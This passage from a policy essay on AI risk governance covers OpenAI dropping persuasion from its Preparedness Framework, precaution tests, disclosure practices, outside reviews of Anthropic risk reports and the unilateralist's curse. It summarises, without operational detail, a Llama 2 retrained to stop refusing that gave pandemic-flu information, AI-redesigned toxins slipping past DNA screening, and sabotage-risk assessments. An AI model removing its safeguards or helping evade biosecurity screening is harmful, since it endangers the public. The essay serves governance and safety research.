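OpenAI deliberately stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how it would handle catastrophic risks, OpenAI wrote that the scientific study of these risks had "fallen far short of where we need to be". Persuasion was one of the four dangers it then tracked, but it removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, possibly helping to swing elections.

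OpenAI itself announced the change in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests why persuasion no longer belonged there. The company will track a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

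Political persuasion fits these criteria badly, because a stolen election would be a disaster for a democracy even if nobody died, and opinions usually shift gradually. There is a reasonable case for concentrating a limited safety staff on weapons and hacking. OpenAI also continues to research some related dangers. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people where an attack requires it, and another research category covers models that deceive their overseers.

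Just over a year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive leading models had become. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. The models came from several companies and included OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

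| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

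The AI models seem to have won by giving people more information, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The study weakens two possible reasons for not testing persuasion, because it shows that persuasion can be clearly measured and that AI can now do something in text conversations that even highly skilled people cannot. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to remove persuasion. The participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas a voter can ignore a political message. Moving someone a few points on a scale is also a much smaller effect than changing an election, and smaller still than causing the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition.

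It also shows what OpenAI gives up by relying on rules and monitoring. A company can ban political campaigns even if it doesn't know how persuasive its model is, but without testing it won't learn that shorter, slower replies remove the model's advantage over experts. A ban on campaigning also doesn't cover a model that shifts someone's views in an ordinary conversation about politics.

Wagner's mechanism could apply here, although lawsuits would have little to do with it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts are poorly equipped to deal with election interference because it rarely causes a concrete injury to a particular person. But under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in a tracked category can't be launched until the company has strong enough safeguards. Removing the category eliminated one rating that could delay a launch. That gave OpenAI an incentive to remove it, but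 it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so for that reason.

### Four tests of a claim of precaution

Since outsiders can't read motives, they need to judge a claim of precaution by what the developer does. Four questions help:

1. Does it hold back the product as well as the test? If the danger is serious enough to rule out studying it, it should usually be serious enough to delay the launch.
2. Does it record the decision? A dated note of who decided, and why, allows someone to check the reasons later.
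3. Does it let someone better placed investigate? A government laboratory may be able to run a test that a company can't run safely.
4. Does it treat the unknown as dangerous? This is the precautionary classification described earlier.

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria pass all four. Some of them gave up their own work towards making the cells. The group published its reasons at length, left others free to test the safe parts of the argument, and assumed that the danger was real. The two AI cases do not pass all four.

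| Question | Unassessed biological models | OpenAI and persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back the product? | Mostly not. 58% come with public code for running them, and developers offer only about 4% solely through a controlled connection | No, though it restricts political uses |
| Records the decision? | Rarely, as far as published papers reveal | Yes, it announced the change and what would replace the tests |
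| Lets others investigate? | Often, since many models are open, but usually only after release | Yes in practice, since outside researchers have tested its models |
| Treats the unknown as dangerous? | Rarely. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, which leave out some data on viruses, are exceptions | Partly, through usage limits and investigations of misuse |

Neither case would pass as precaution, but most of these developers never claimed precaution as their reason, and neither did OpenAI, which said it was managing the risk in other ways. A developer that fails the four tests may be strategically ignorant, but it may also be careless or have decided that other risks matter more. The missing records for biological models are consistent with neglect, whereas OpenAI's announcement looks like a decision about priorities, made openly, that people can reasonably dispute.

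The tests also differ in how easily a developer could fake a pass. A memo takes almost no effort to write, and a clever writer can make self-interest sound responsible. Holding back a product costs a lot of money, and a strategically ignorant company is trying to avoid that loss. If a company does hold a product back, its claim deserves to be taken seriously even if its paperwork is poor. Letting others investigate is also fairly convincing, particularly if the company agrees in advance not to sue or ban researchers who find something embarrassing.

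### Laws that require someone to look

Wagner's history of chemical regulation suggests that the law has to require companies to investigate their products' dangers, because making them disclose what they already know isn't enough. She cites a National Research Council study of how many products had enough data for even a partial assessment of their dangers to health. Where testing was required, the share was 94% for pesticides, 92% for drugs and 95% for food additives. It was about 10% for largely unregulated chemicals. Companies might test a drug more thoroughly than an industrial solvent even if the law didn't require it, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

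The European Union comes closest to this kind of duty for AI. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and assess and reduce the risks. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model is capable enough to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must examine:

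- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale hacking
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people

OpenAI signed the European code three months after removing persuasion from its own framework, and so committed to assessing much the same danger. But companies send their assessments to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing at all.

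California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, leaves more decisions to the company. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they launch a new model. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The harm must come from weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. A company can choose its own tests and leave out political persuasion, but it would break the law if it left out any of the subjects the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely.

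These laws do little about specialised biological models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. Lower thresholds would also cover thousands of harmless models, because a biological model's danger depends more on its data and purpose than on its size.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose reviewing the risks and benefits of such models before anyone builds them, with criteria for which projects need a review. They think this is realistic because most of the developers are academics, and universities already review other kinds of risky research. A review at that stage can also change what data a team uses, which is much easier than removing a capability from a finished model. But committees also reviewed the mousepox experiment in advance,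 and apparently never asked how others might use the result. Reviewers of biological models would need to ask that explicitly. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that others want the government to review powerful new models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultations.

A legal duty to test can still produce little useful information. By 1989, more than a decade after Congress gave the EPA power to demand research on chemicals, the agency had complete test data for only six and had not finished assessing any of them. An AI company could also meet its deadline with a weak evaluation that made little effort to draw out the model's capabilities. A regulator therefore needs enough expertise to reject bad tests and enough staff to read the results.

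Courts could fill some of the gaps. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to get companies to produce the missing research. Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of knowing about a danger by giving companies a dependable defence if they test to a high standard and act on what they find. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn against letting companies escape liability too readily by complying with regulations, which may be out of date or shaped by the industry. A company should at least lose this protection if it ignored a danger that its own staff noticed but the required tests missed.

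A duty to assess must also allow for genuine precaution, because some tests are too dangerous to run. The law could let developers skip a test if they gave the regulator their reasons in confidence and adopted the safeguards that a bad result would have required. A company trying to save money or avoid delay would then gain very little by skipping the test.

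## Withholding findings while letting others check them

When a developer studies a dangerous capability and keeps the results secret, everyone else has to take its word for what it found. If it says its model is dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether it is right, mistaken or advertising, and they can't check a claim that the model is safe either. Secrecy may still be sensible when the knowledge is dangerous, but it also makes errors harder to find. The mistaken belief that no antitoxin worked on botulinum toxin H probably lasted longer because so few laboratories could test it.

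### The 2023 dispute over open-weight models

In October 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues described a hackathon in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Participants tried to use Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to learn how to obtain a pandemic flu virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but a version retrained not to refuse gave some participants what the team judged to be nearly all the key information. The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire such viruses, however carefully developers had safeguarded the models.

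The blogger 1a3orn replied within weeks in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn mainly objected that nobody at the hackathon had tried the same task with only the internet, so the exercise couldn't show that the model had added anything. 1a3orn also argued that the evidence in other papers cited in favour of restricting open models was little better.

The team could have run an internet-only group and published both success rates without helping terrorists, so secrecy doesn't explain the missing comparison. The claim about "key information" is harder to check safely. A reader would need a list of what counts as key and a copy of the model's answers, which together would come close to being the guide that everyone was worried about, so neither sceptics nor supporters could settle whether the claim was true. The two small studies described earlier, which did have internet-only groups, soon found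 no significant advantage for people using the models of the time. That favoured 1a3orn's view of existing models, but Gopal and colleagues had been warning about future ones.

Companies also asked the public to take their findings on trust. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* reported that the models of the time showed "the first very early signs" of national security risks, but described the evidence publicly only in general terms.

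The same argument came up when Anthropic made strong claims about a model's computer security skills without releasing the model to the public. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who objected that Anthropic gave no false-alarm rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She thought that withholding the model suited Anthropic's image while stopping experts from validating its claims. Another expert, Henry Ajder, did not think this was theatre and thought the claims looked substantial. Whoever is right, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a false-alarm rate. Both disputes were partly about evidence that the developers or researchers could have produced and published safely.

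### Trusting the people who know

Some people working on biosecurity in the effective altruism community complain that secrecy has made their field deferential. Newcomers can't easily learn which subjects are too dangerous to discuss, because a senior colleague would have to discuss those subjects to identify them. So newcomers work from a short list of approved ideas. A few senior people and funders end up setting the field's priorities, and hardly anyone else can criticize their reasoning.

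Withholding findings also makes it hard to persuade outsiders. Suppose a campaigner wants governments to stockpile high-quality respirators against an engineered pandemic. At 500 dollars each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost about 40 billion dollars, and they would need replacing every few years. A finance minister will want to know why an ordinary pandemic plan isn't enough, and a campaigner who can't give the reason will struggle to make the case.

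Defenders of discretion reasonably reply that nobody can take back a disclosure, whereas researchers can correct too much deference later. They add that newcomers don't need the details of an attack to compare defences that would work against many attacks, and that people in every technical field expect beginners to trust those who know more.

This reply is stronger for attack details than for priorities, because a small group that is wrong about which danger matters most may never meet the person who could have pointed out the mistake.

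### Between silence and full publication

A developer has several ways to reveal part of what it knows.

| Option | What outsiders learn | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a restriction exists | Somebody looked and is holding something back | The findings and the reasons |
| Publish the method but not the results | Whether the test was any good | What it found |
| Redact the report | The argument and some of the evidence | Whether the hidden parts support the argument |
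| Release in stages | How people use each version before the next appears | Whether the next version will be similar |
| Give access to vetted researchers | The researchers' verdict | Their competence and independence |
| Report confidentially to a government | At most, that officials know | What officials heard and what they did about it |

Publishing a test's methods is useful because readers can often spot a weak test from its design. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in 2025 that multiple-choice and similar question sets were the only biological tests whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret, since they could usually look at sample questions. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies hadn't described their other tests in enough detail for readers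 to work out what a score meant. They could have said more about the tasks and scoring while keeping the model's answers secret. Publishing full question sets could make the tests less reliable, because later models may train on them and score well from memory.

When Anthropic published its assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, it said it had removed some text because it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and some because it was commercially sensitive and the public would not benefit enough from seeing it. It gave the redacted text to its technical staff and some outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR, and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the argument, and finds the evidence generally clear. Other readers, though, cannot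 tell which redactions were made to prevent misuse and which were made for commercial reasons. Marking each redaction with its reason would fix this with very little effort.

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first, then two larger ones, and the full model only in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the versions already public, and OpenAI gave a few universities earlier access to larger ones. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

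That outcome doesn't show whether the delay worked or was never necessary. The delay also depended on nobody else releasing a comparable model first, and in August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own replica of the full model. Staged release is most informative when a small version behaves much like a large one. If a capability appears only in the largest version, the early stages could be falsely reassuring.

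### Repairing DNA screening before publishing

Biosecurity researchers combined several of these options in one case. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a dangerous protein so that this software no longer recognized it. The team made none of the proteins, so the study did not show whether they would be toxic.

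Wittmann and colleagues had found the weakness about two years earlier. Like security researchers who find an unknown flaw in a program, they warned the people who could repair it before telling anyone else. Makers of several screening programs ran the redesigned sequences through their own software and confirmed the finding. This was a useful check because the firms had strong commercial reasons to dispute it. The firms and the researchers then developed improvements together, and suppliers began using them before the paper came out.

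*Bioweapons*, an unsigned online research report, says that more than 75% of the AI-designed toxins got past screening before the repair and that the software detected about 97% afterwards. The improvement was less clear-cut than those figures suggest, because the programs differed widely before the repair and the later figure covers only the designs that seemed most likely to work. About 3% of those still got through, and someone who can try more than once has a better chance of succeeding, so suppliers need to notice repeated suspicious orders as well as judge each one separately. Better software also makes no difference at a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

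The published paper explains the problem and the improvement in general terms. A separate organization, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the sensitive data and code, which the team divided into tiers by hazard. Researchers apply to IBBIS, experts review their identity and reasons, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. An endowment funds the arrangement, which also includes a way to release material that is no longer dangerous and a plan for another custodian to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Scientists who wanted the toxin H sequence in 2013 had no comparable organization to apply to.

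IBBIS develops screening software itself, and one of its staff co-wrote the paper, so a critic whose request it refused might reasonably want a second opinion. The two-year wait was also risky, because anyone could have downloaded the same design tools and found the weakness while suppliers were still exposed.

The gamble made sense mainly because the flaw could be repaired and only a few organizations had to repair it. Many AI capabilities create risks that can't be fixed this way. If a language model can coach someone through growing a virus, its developer can improve the filters, but no software update can make people immune to the virus.

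### Outside reviewers who see the unredacted version

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A separate section on the production of novel chemical and biological weapons describes the threat, the model's abilities and the company's safeguards, and gives an overall verdict. The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological material and published its conclusions. SecureBio called this the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's recommended reading list, *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

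Reviewers with the right expertise read everything the company relied on, ask questions about it, and tell the public whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. This lets the company withhold the hazardous part without making the public depend on the company alone.

A review of another section of the same report shows that outside checking needn't be a formality. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument, though it did not claim that the risk was high. A reader with only the public version would have struggled to establish that the support was inadequate, because Anthropic might have held the missing evidence privately.

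But reviewers can catch a mistake only if the company's files contain some sign of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that became known after the February report. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April, a malicious person could probably have got a job testing its models at one of its suppliers. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' conversations for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

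Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it still downgraded its February verdict. An outside reviewer given the February evidence would have missed the problem too. The later search has a similar weakness, because staff read only the conversations that Anthropic's own model flagged. An outside reviewer could check for missed problems by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

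Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, and the updated version does not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's strongest model.

It is also hard to find independent reviewers, because few groups have the necessary expertise and they tend to work with the companies they assess. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size that year as it built tests of whether models increase people's ability to cause harm. Anthropic uses a virology test that SecureBio designed. A reviewer that wants to see a company's next model has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, though this does not make SecureBio's judgement unreliable. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that SecureBio has published principles for staying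 independent of the companies whose models it grades.

Anthropic also doesn't have to invite outsiders to check its findings. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders using only public evidence, agrees that this later model probably can't replace the specialists needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it calls the lack of any disclosed third-party assessment of these capabilities "highly concerning", especially because Anthropic had let outsiders examine other risks. It recommends following the example of SecureBio's review.

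The Mythos reviewers found a surprising amount to criticize without secret material. They noticed that fewer than ten experts may have supplied most of the evidence, and that only three had judged the model's help with chemical weapons. They also questioned one automated test in which people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens, worth about 50 dollars. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They could make this criticism because Anthropic had published the test's conditions, but they would have needed access to the model to find out whether a bigger budget would have changed the score.

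### A committee for withheld material

The decision to withhold findings also needs checking. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective secrecy unless someone specifies who decides what to withhold, by what criteria, and who is accountable for the decision.

Navaie proposes a review committee for each restriction, with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert on the subject. If the decision affects whether a company launches a model or a government adopts a policy, a standing body should make it and keep minutes, much as ethics boards do for medical experiments. The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

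1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. Which level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
5. A date or event that will make it reconsider.

The four levels, from least to most strict, are full publication, publication with redactions, sharing with vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even at the strictest level, the researchers say immediately that they are withholding something and why. A public log records the type of material, the level, the review date and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can appeal, and a second committee then reconsiders the case. At least half of that committee's members are new to the case.

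Using the form would have improved some of the decisions described earlier. For example, a committee filling in the first two parts would have had to deal with the contradiction in Liu and colleagues' reasons for withholding their ABC-Bench prompt. The review date is perhaps the most valuable part, because without one, findings stay secret until somebody remembers to ask about them.

Several problems remain. The lead researcher helps to judge a restriction on their own work and may well choose the other committee members. Someone who appeals hasn't seen the material, so they can argue that the committee was biased or the stated threat implausible, but not that the material is harmless. The log can create an attention hazard if it describes the material too specifically, and it gives a spy the names of people who have seen the material. Most importantly for unstudied risk, the procedure starts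 only when researchers have something to withhold, so it doesn't apply to a company that never ran the test.

Journals, funders and laboratories would also have to adopt the proposal voluntarily, and the field doesn't yet routinely check its work. Navaie examined ten papers on AI safety and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. But nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously.

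### Telling the people who can act

A committee can decide that a finding is too dangerous to publish, but someone may still urgently need to know about it. Security researchers have an established process for this called coordinated disclosure, in which a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately and the maker fixes it before the details become public. In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a similar process for dual-use AI capabilities in the United States.

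Under the proposal, anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous capability, whether at the developer, a testing group or a university, reports it to a government coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

For example, a developer might discover before launch that its model is unusually good at breaking into the systems that run power stations. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the energy department and the operators. They use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the developer launches it. With a biological design tool that anybody can download, there is no launch to delay, but the government can at least track how the tool improves and start work on countermeasures.

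The idea of reporting predates the 2024 proposal. Anthropic's 2023 account of its red-teaming said the company was setting up a process for laboratories to report such risks to others. President Biden's executive order on AI also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government their test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2024 proposal had already called the order inadequate, partly because no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer dangers.

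Coordinated disclosure depends on good tests, which the proposal explicitly assumes will exist, and on a clear definition of what to report. If the definition is vague, nervous companies may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others may stay silent for fear that the legal protections won't cover their reports. As with chemicals, a duty to report findings gives companies a reason to avoid making any, unless they also have a duty to test.

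The deeper problem is that the government then holds the secret. American intelligence agencies have sometimes kept software flaws secret so they could exploit them, and an agency might want to do the same with an AI capability. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the coordinator had passed on a warning, ignored it or given it to the wrong people. The coordinator could partly remedy this by publishing the number of reports in each broad category and how long defenders took to respond, and by letting an inspector read the files.

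### How much an outside tester gets to see

Reviewers who read a company's evidence depend on the tests it chose to run, so it's better if they can also test the model themselves. What they can learn from their own tests depends on their access to the model. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access that would help define it.

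| Level | What the testers get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They can also see part of the model's internal processing, and get substantial information about it | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | They can examine all of the model's internals and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a launch that depends on the result |

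A tester who can only ask questions may not be able to tell whether a model can't do something or won't. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, as does testing a version that doesn't refuse. Retraining the model helps more, because it may reveal abilities that no question would bring out. Finding no dangerous abilities at AL1 is therefore weak evidence about what someone who stole the model's weights could do.

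Testers also need enough time. Apollo Research, a testing group, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas some assessments last more than 20 working days. In a week, testers can run existing tests, but they have little chance to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to find out whether a strange result came from the model or from a mistake in their own software.

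Giving evaluators more access to a model also creates more risk. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack, and even partial information about how the model chooses its words can help someone work out its size and design. An honest evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Other industries handle similar problems with accounts that expire automatically, separate duties for different staff, and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision. Technical systems can also let an evaluator test a model without getting a copy, but some are slow and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

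Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of models and safety decisions as well as the models themselves, because even the deepest access to a model doesn't reveal how the company behaves. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that anyone does today, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, an outside review can find fault with a company's evidence but can't prove that the company has shown everything.

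Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would make it hard for the board to claim later that it didn't know about unwelcome findings. They also want auditors to disclose who pays them, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At present, developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment, and whether the public sees it.

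### Protecting the people who check

Some researchers test a model that is already on sale, without any contract with the company. To find out whether the model gives dangerous help, they have to ask it for some, which usually breaks the terms of use. The company may close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and to stop suspending researchers' accounts for it.

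The objection is that a terrorist can claim to be a researcher. A company can ask people to register first, work only on monitored accounts and report their findings privately. But if the company alone decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics. An independent body could vet applicants instead, as IBBIS does for the screening data.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours that protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and that leave no gap in liability. An auditor who carelessly leaks a dangerous transcript should still be held responsible, even if the audit was well meant. A company can promise not to sue a biologist, but it can't stop a prosecutor from treating the biologist's work as weapons research, so only governments can remove that risk.

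Developers would like protection too, since fear of liability discourages them from looking for dangers. But a law that shielded any company that had hired an auditor would give companies a reason to choose the auditor who would look least closely. In a framework for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) supports requiring developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results, and does not ask for a liability shield in return for complying.

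## Who should decide what is left unstudied

The public may lose very little when one laboratory declines to study a dangerous capability, because another can do the work. But if every laboratory declines, nobody finds out how large the danger is, and possibly nobody notices that the question is still open.

If a developer chooses not to study a dangerous capability, whether others can study it depends largely on who has access to the model. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so thousands of people could still study the capability. Only the developer of an unreleased closed model can test it or give others access, so if the developer does neither, the capability will in practice go unstudied.

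One group's refusal to run a study it thinks is too dangerous also achieves less as a precaution when more people could run the study, because the group can't stop them.

### The most optimistic group decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg examined what happens when several groups could each take the same step alone. They assumed that every group wants what is best for everyone but relies on its own judgement, which may be wrong. The step happens if even one group chooses to take it. The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic group decides for everybody, and that group is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

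One example Bostrom and colleagues give is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made one in 1859 when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

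The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the chance that one group wrongly judges a harmful study to be safe. That group declines with chance 1 − p. If the groups' mistakes are independent, all n of them decline with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to run a study, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For that chance to be only 10%, as it is with one group, each of the ten could have only about a 1% chance of error.

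However, mistakes are rarely independent. If all ten groups relied on the same reassuring paper, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall back towards 10%. The curse is also weaker when the danger is obvious. In the model, each group's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the typical error is 1 and the true value is −1, one group has a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten groups will. If the true value is −2, the chances fall to about 2% and 21%.

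A very large number of people can retrain an open-weight model. If a thousand of them could make it more dangerous, and each has a 1% chance of deciding to, somebody almost certainly will. A developer that declines to try the same retraining before release therefore prevents very little.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three broad remedies. One is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this doesn't help if sharing the evidence is the dangerous step. Another is for a group that can't consult the others to correct for the curse by asking what the study would be worth if everyone else had considered it and said no. In one version of the model, a group should go ahead when its estimate of the value exceeds a threshold, which is 0 if no other group could act, 0.54 if two groups could, and 1 if four could.

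The last remedy is to keep your opinion but let someone else decide, for example through a majority vote, an existing law or a common authority. If ten groups with independent 10% error rates vote on a harmful study, the chance that six or more wrongly approve it is about one in 7,000. Requiring a unanimous vote would block too many worthwhile studies. If a worthwhile study needs approval from all ten groups, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

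The main objection to deference is that it protects whatever a timid majority already believes. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

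*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that a general rule of conformity would add to the pressure on dissenters, who can already lose friends, funding and promotion, and who have the hard task of working out a better way of doing things. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but says that the potential harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor.

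That last claim is too confident. The scientists who made the mousepox virus and the 40,000 toxic designs meant well, and the drug designers had never thought about misuse before. But the essay is right about most research, where others can correct a mistake and deference mainly slows learning. Deferring makes the most sense when a study could do irreversible harm and the other groups have examined the question themselves. A commenter on the essay points out that ten groups that all take their opinion from one senior scientist provide little more evidence than that scientist alone. The commenter suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would preserve the disagreement that makes a vote useful.

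The model also assumes that everyone is trying to do good. An AI company has money at stake as well, so it may run a risky study because the result would be profitable, or skip a useful one because the result would be embarrassing. Sharing evidence won't remove these motives, which is a reason to give the final decision to someone with less to gain.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Sometimes a study is safe enough and everyone wants the result, but each group would rather someone else did the work. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a test costs 50 units to run, and each group gains 100 if anybody runs it. A group that knew it was the only one able to run the test would do so, for a net gain of 50. When several groups are able to, each would gain the full 100 if another ran it.

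If the groups can't coordinate and all behave alike, each ends up running the test with some chance c, at which it would do no better by changing its plan. That happens when the cost equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else runs the test:

50 = 100 × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

With two groups, each has a 50% chance of running the test, so there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten groups, each group's chance falls to about 7%, and the chance that nobody runs the test rises to 46%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a test can become less likely as more groups become able to run it.

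Secrecy makes it harder for real groups to talk to one another, which ought to solve the problem. A university biologist who finds no published results on a danger may assume a government laboratory has studied it and kept the results secret. The laboratory may assume the developer tested for it before launch. Both assumptions are reasonable, but both could be false. The manufacturers in Wagner's study had the same trouble among their own departments.

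In the same field, careful groups can each leave a useful study to the others while a careless group runs a dangerous one that all the others rejected, which is the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote doesn't solve the first problem, because every group may vote for the useful study and still not do it. Somebody has to be responsible for it. A simple register could show which organization, if any, has agreed to study each broad type of danger. It wouldn't need to include results. A public list of neglected dangers might interest attackers, so the entries should be broad, or the list should go only to the groups that could fill the gaps.

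### Three ways of deciding

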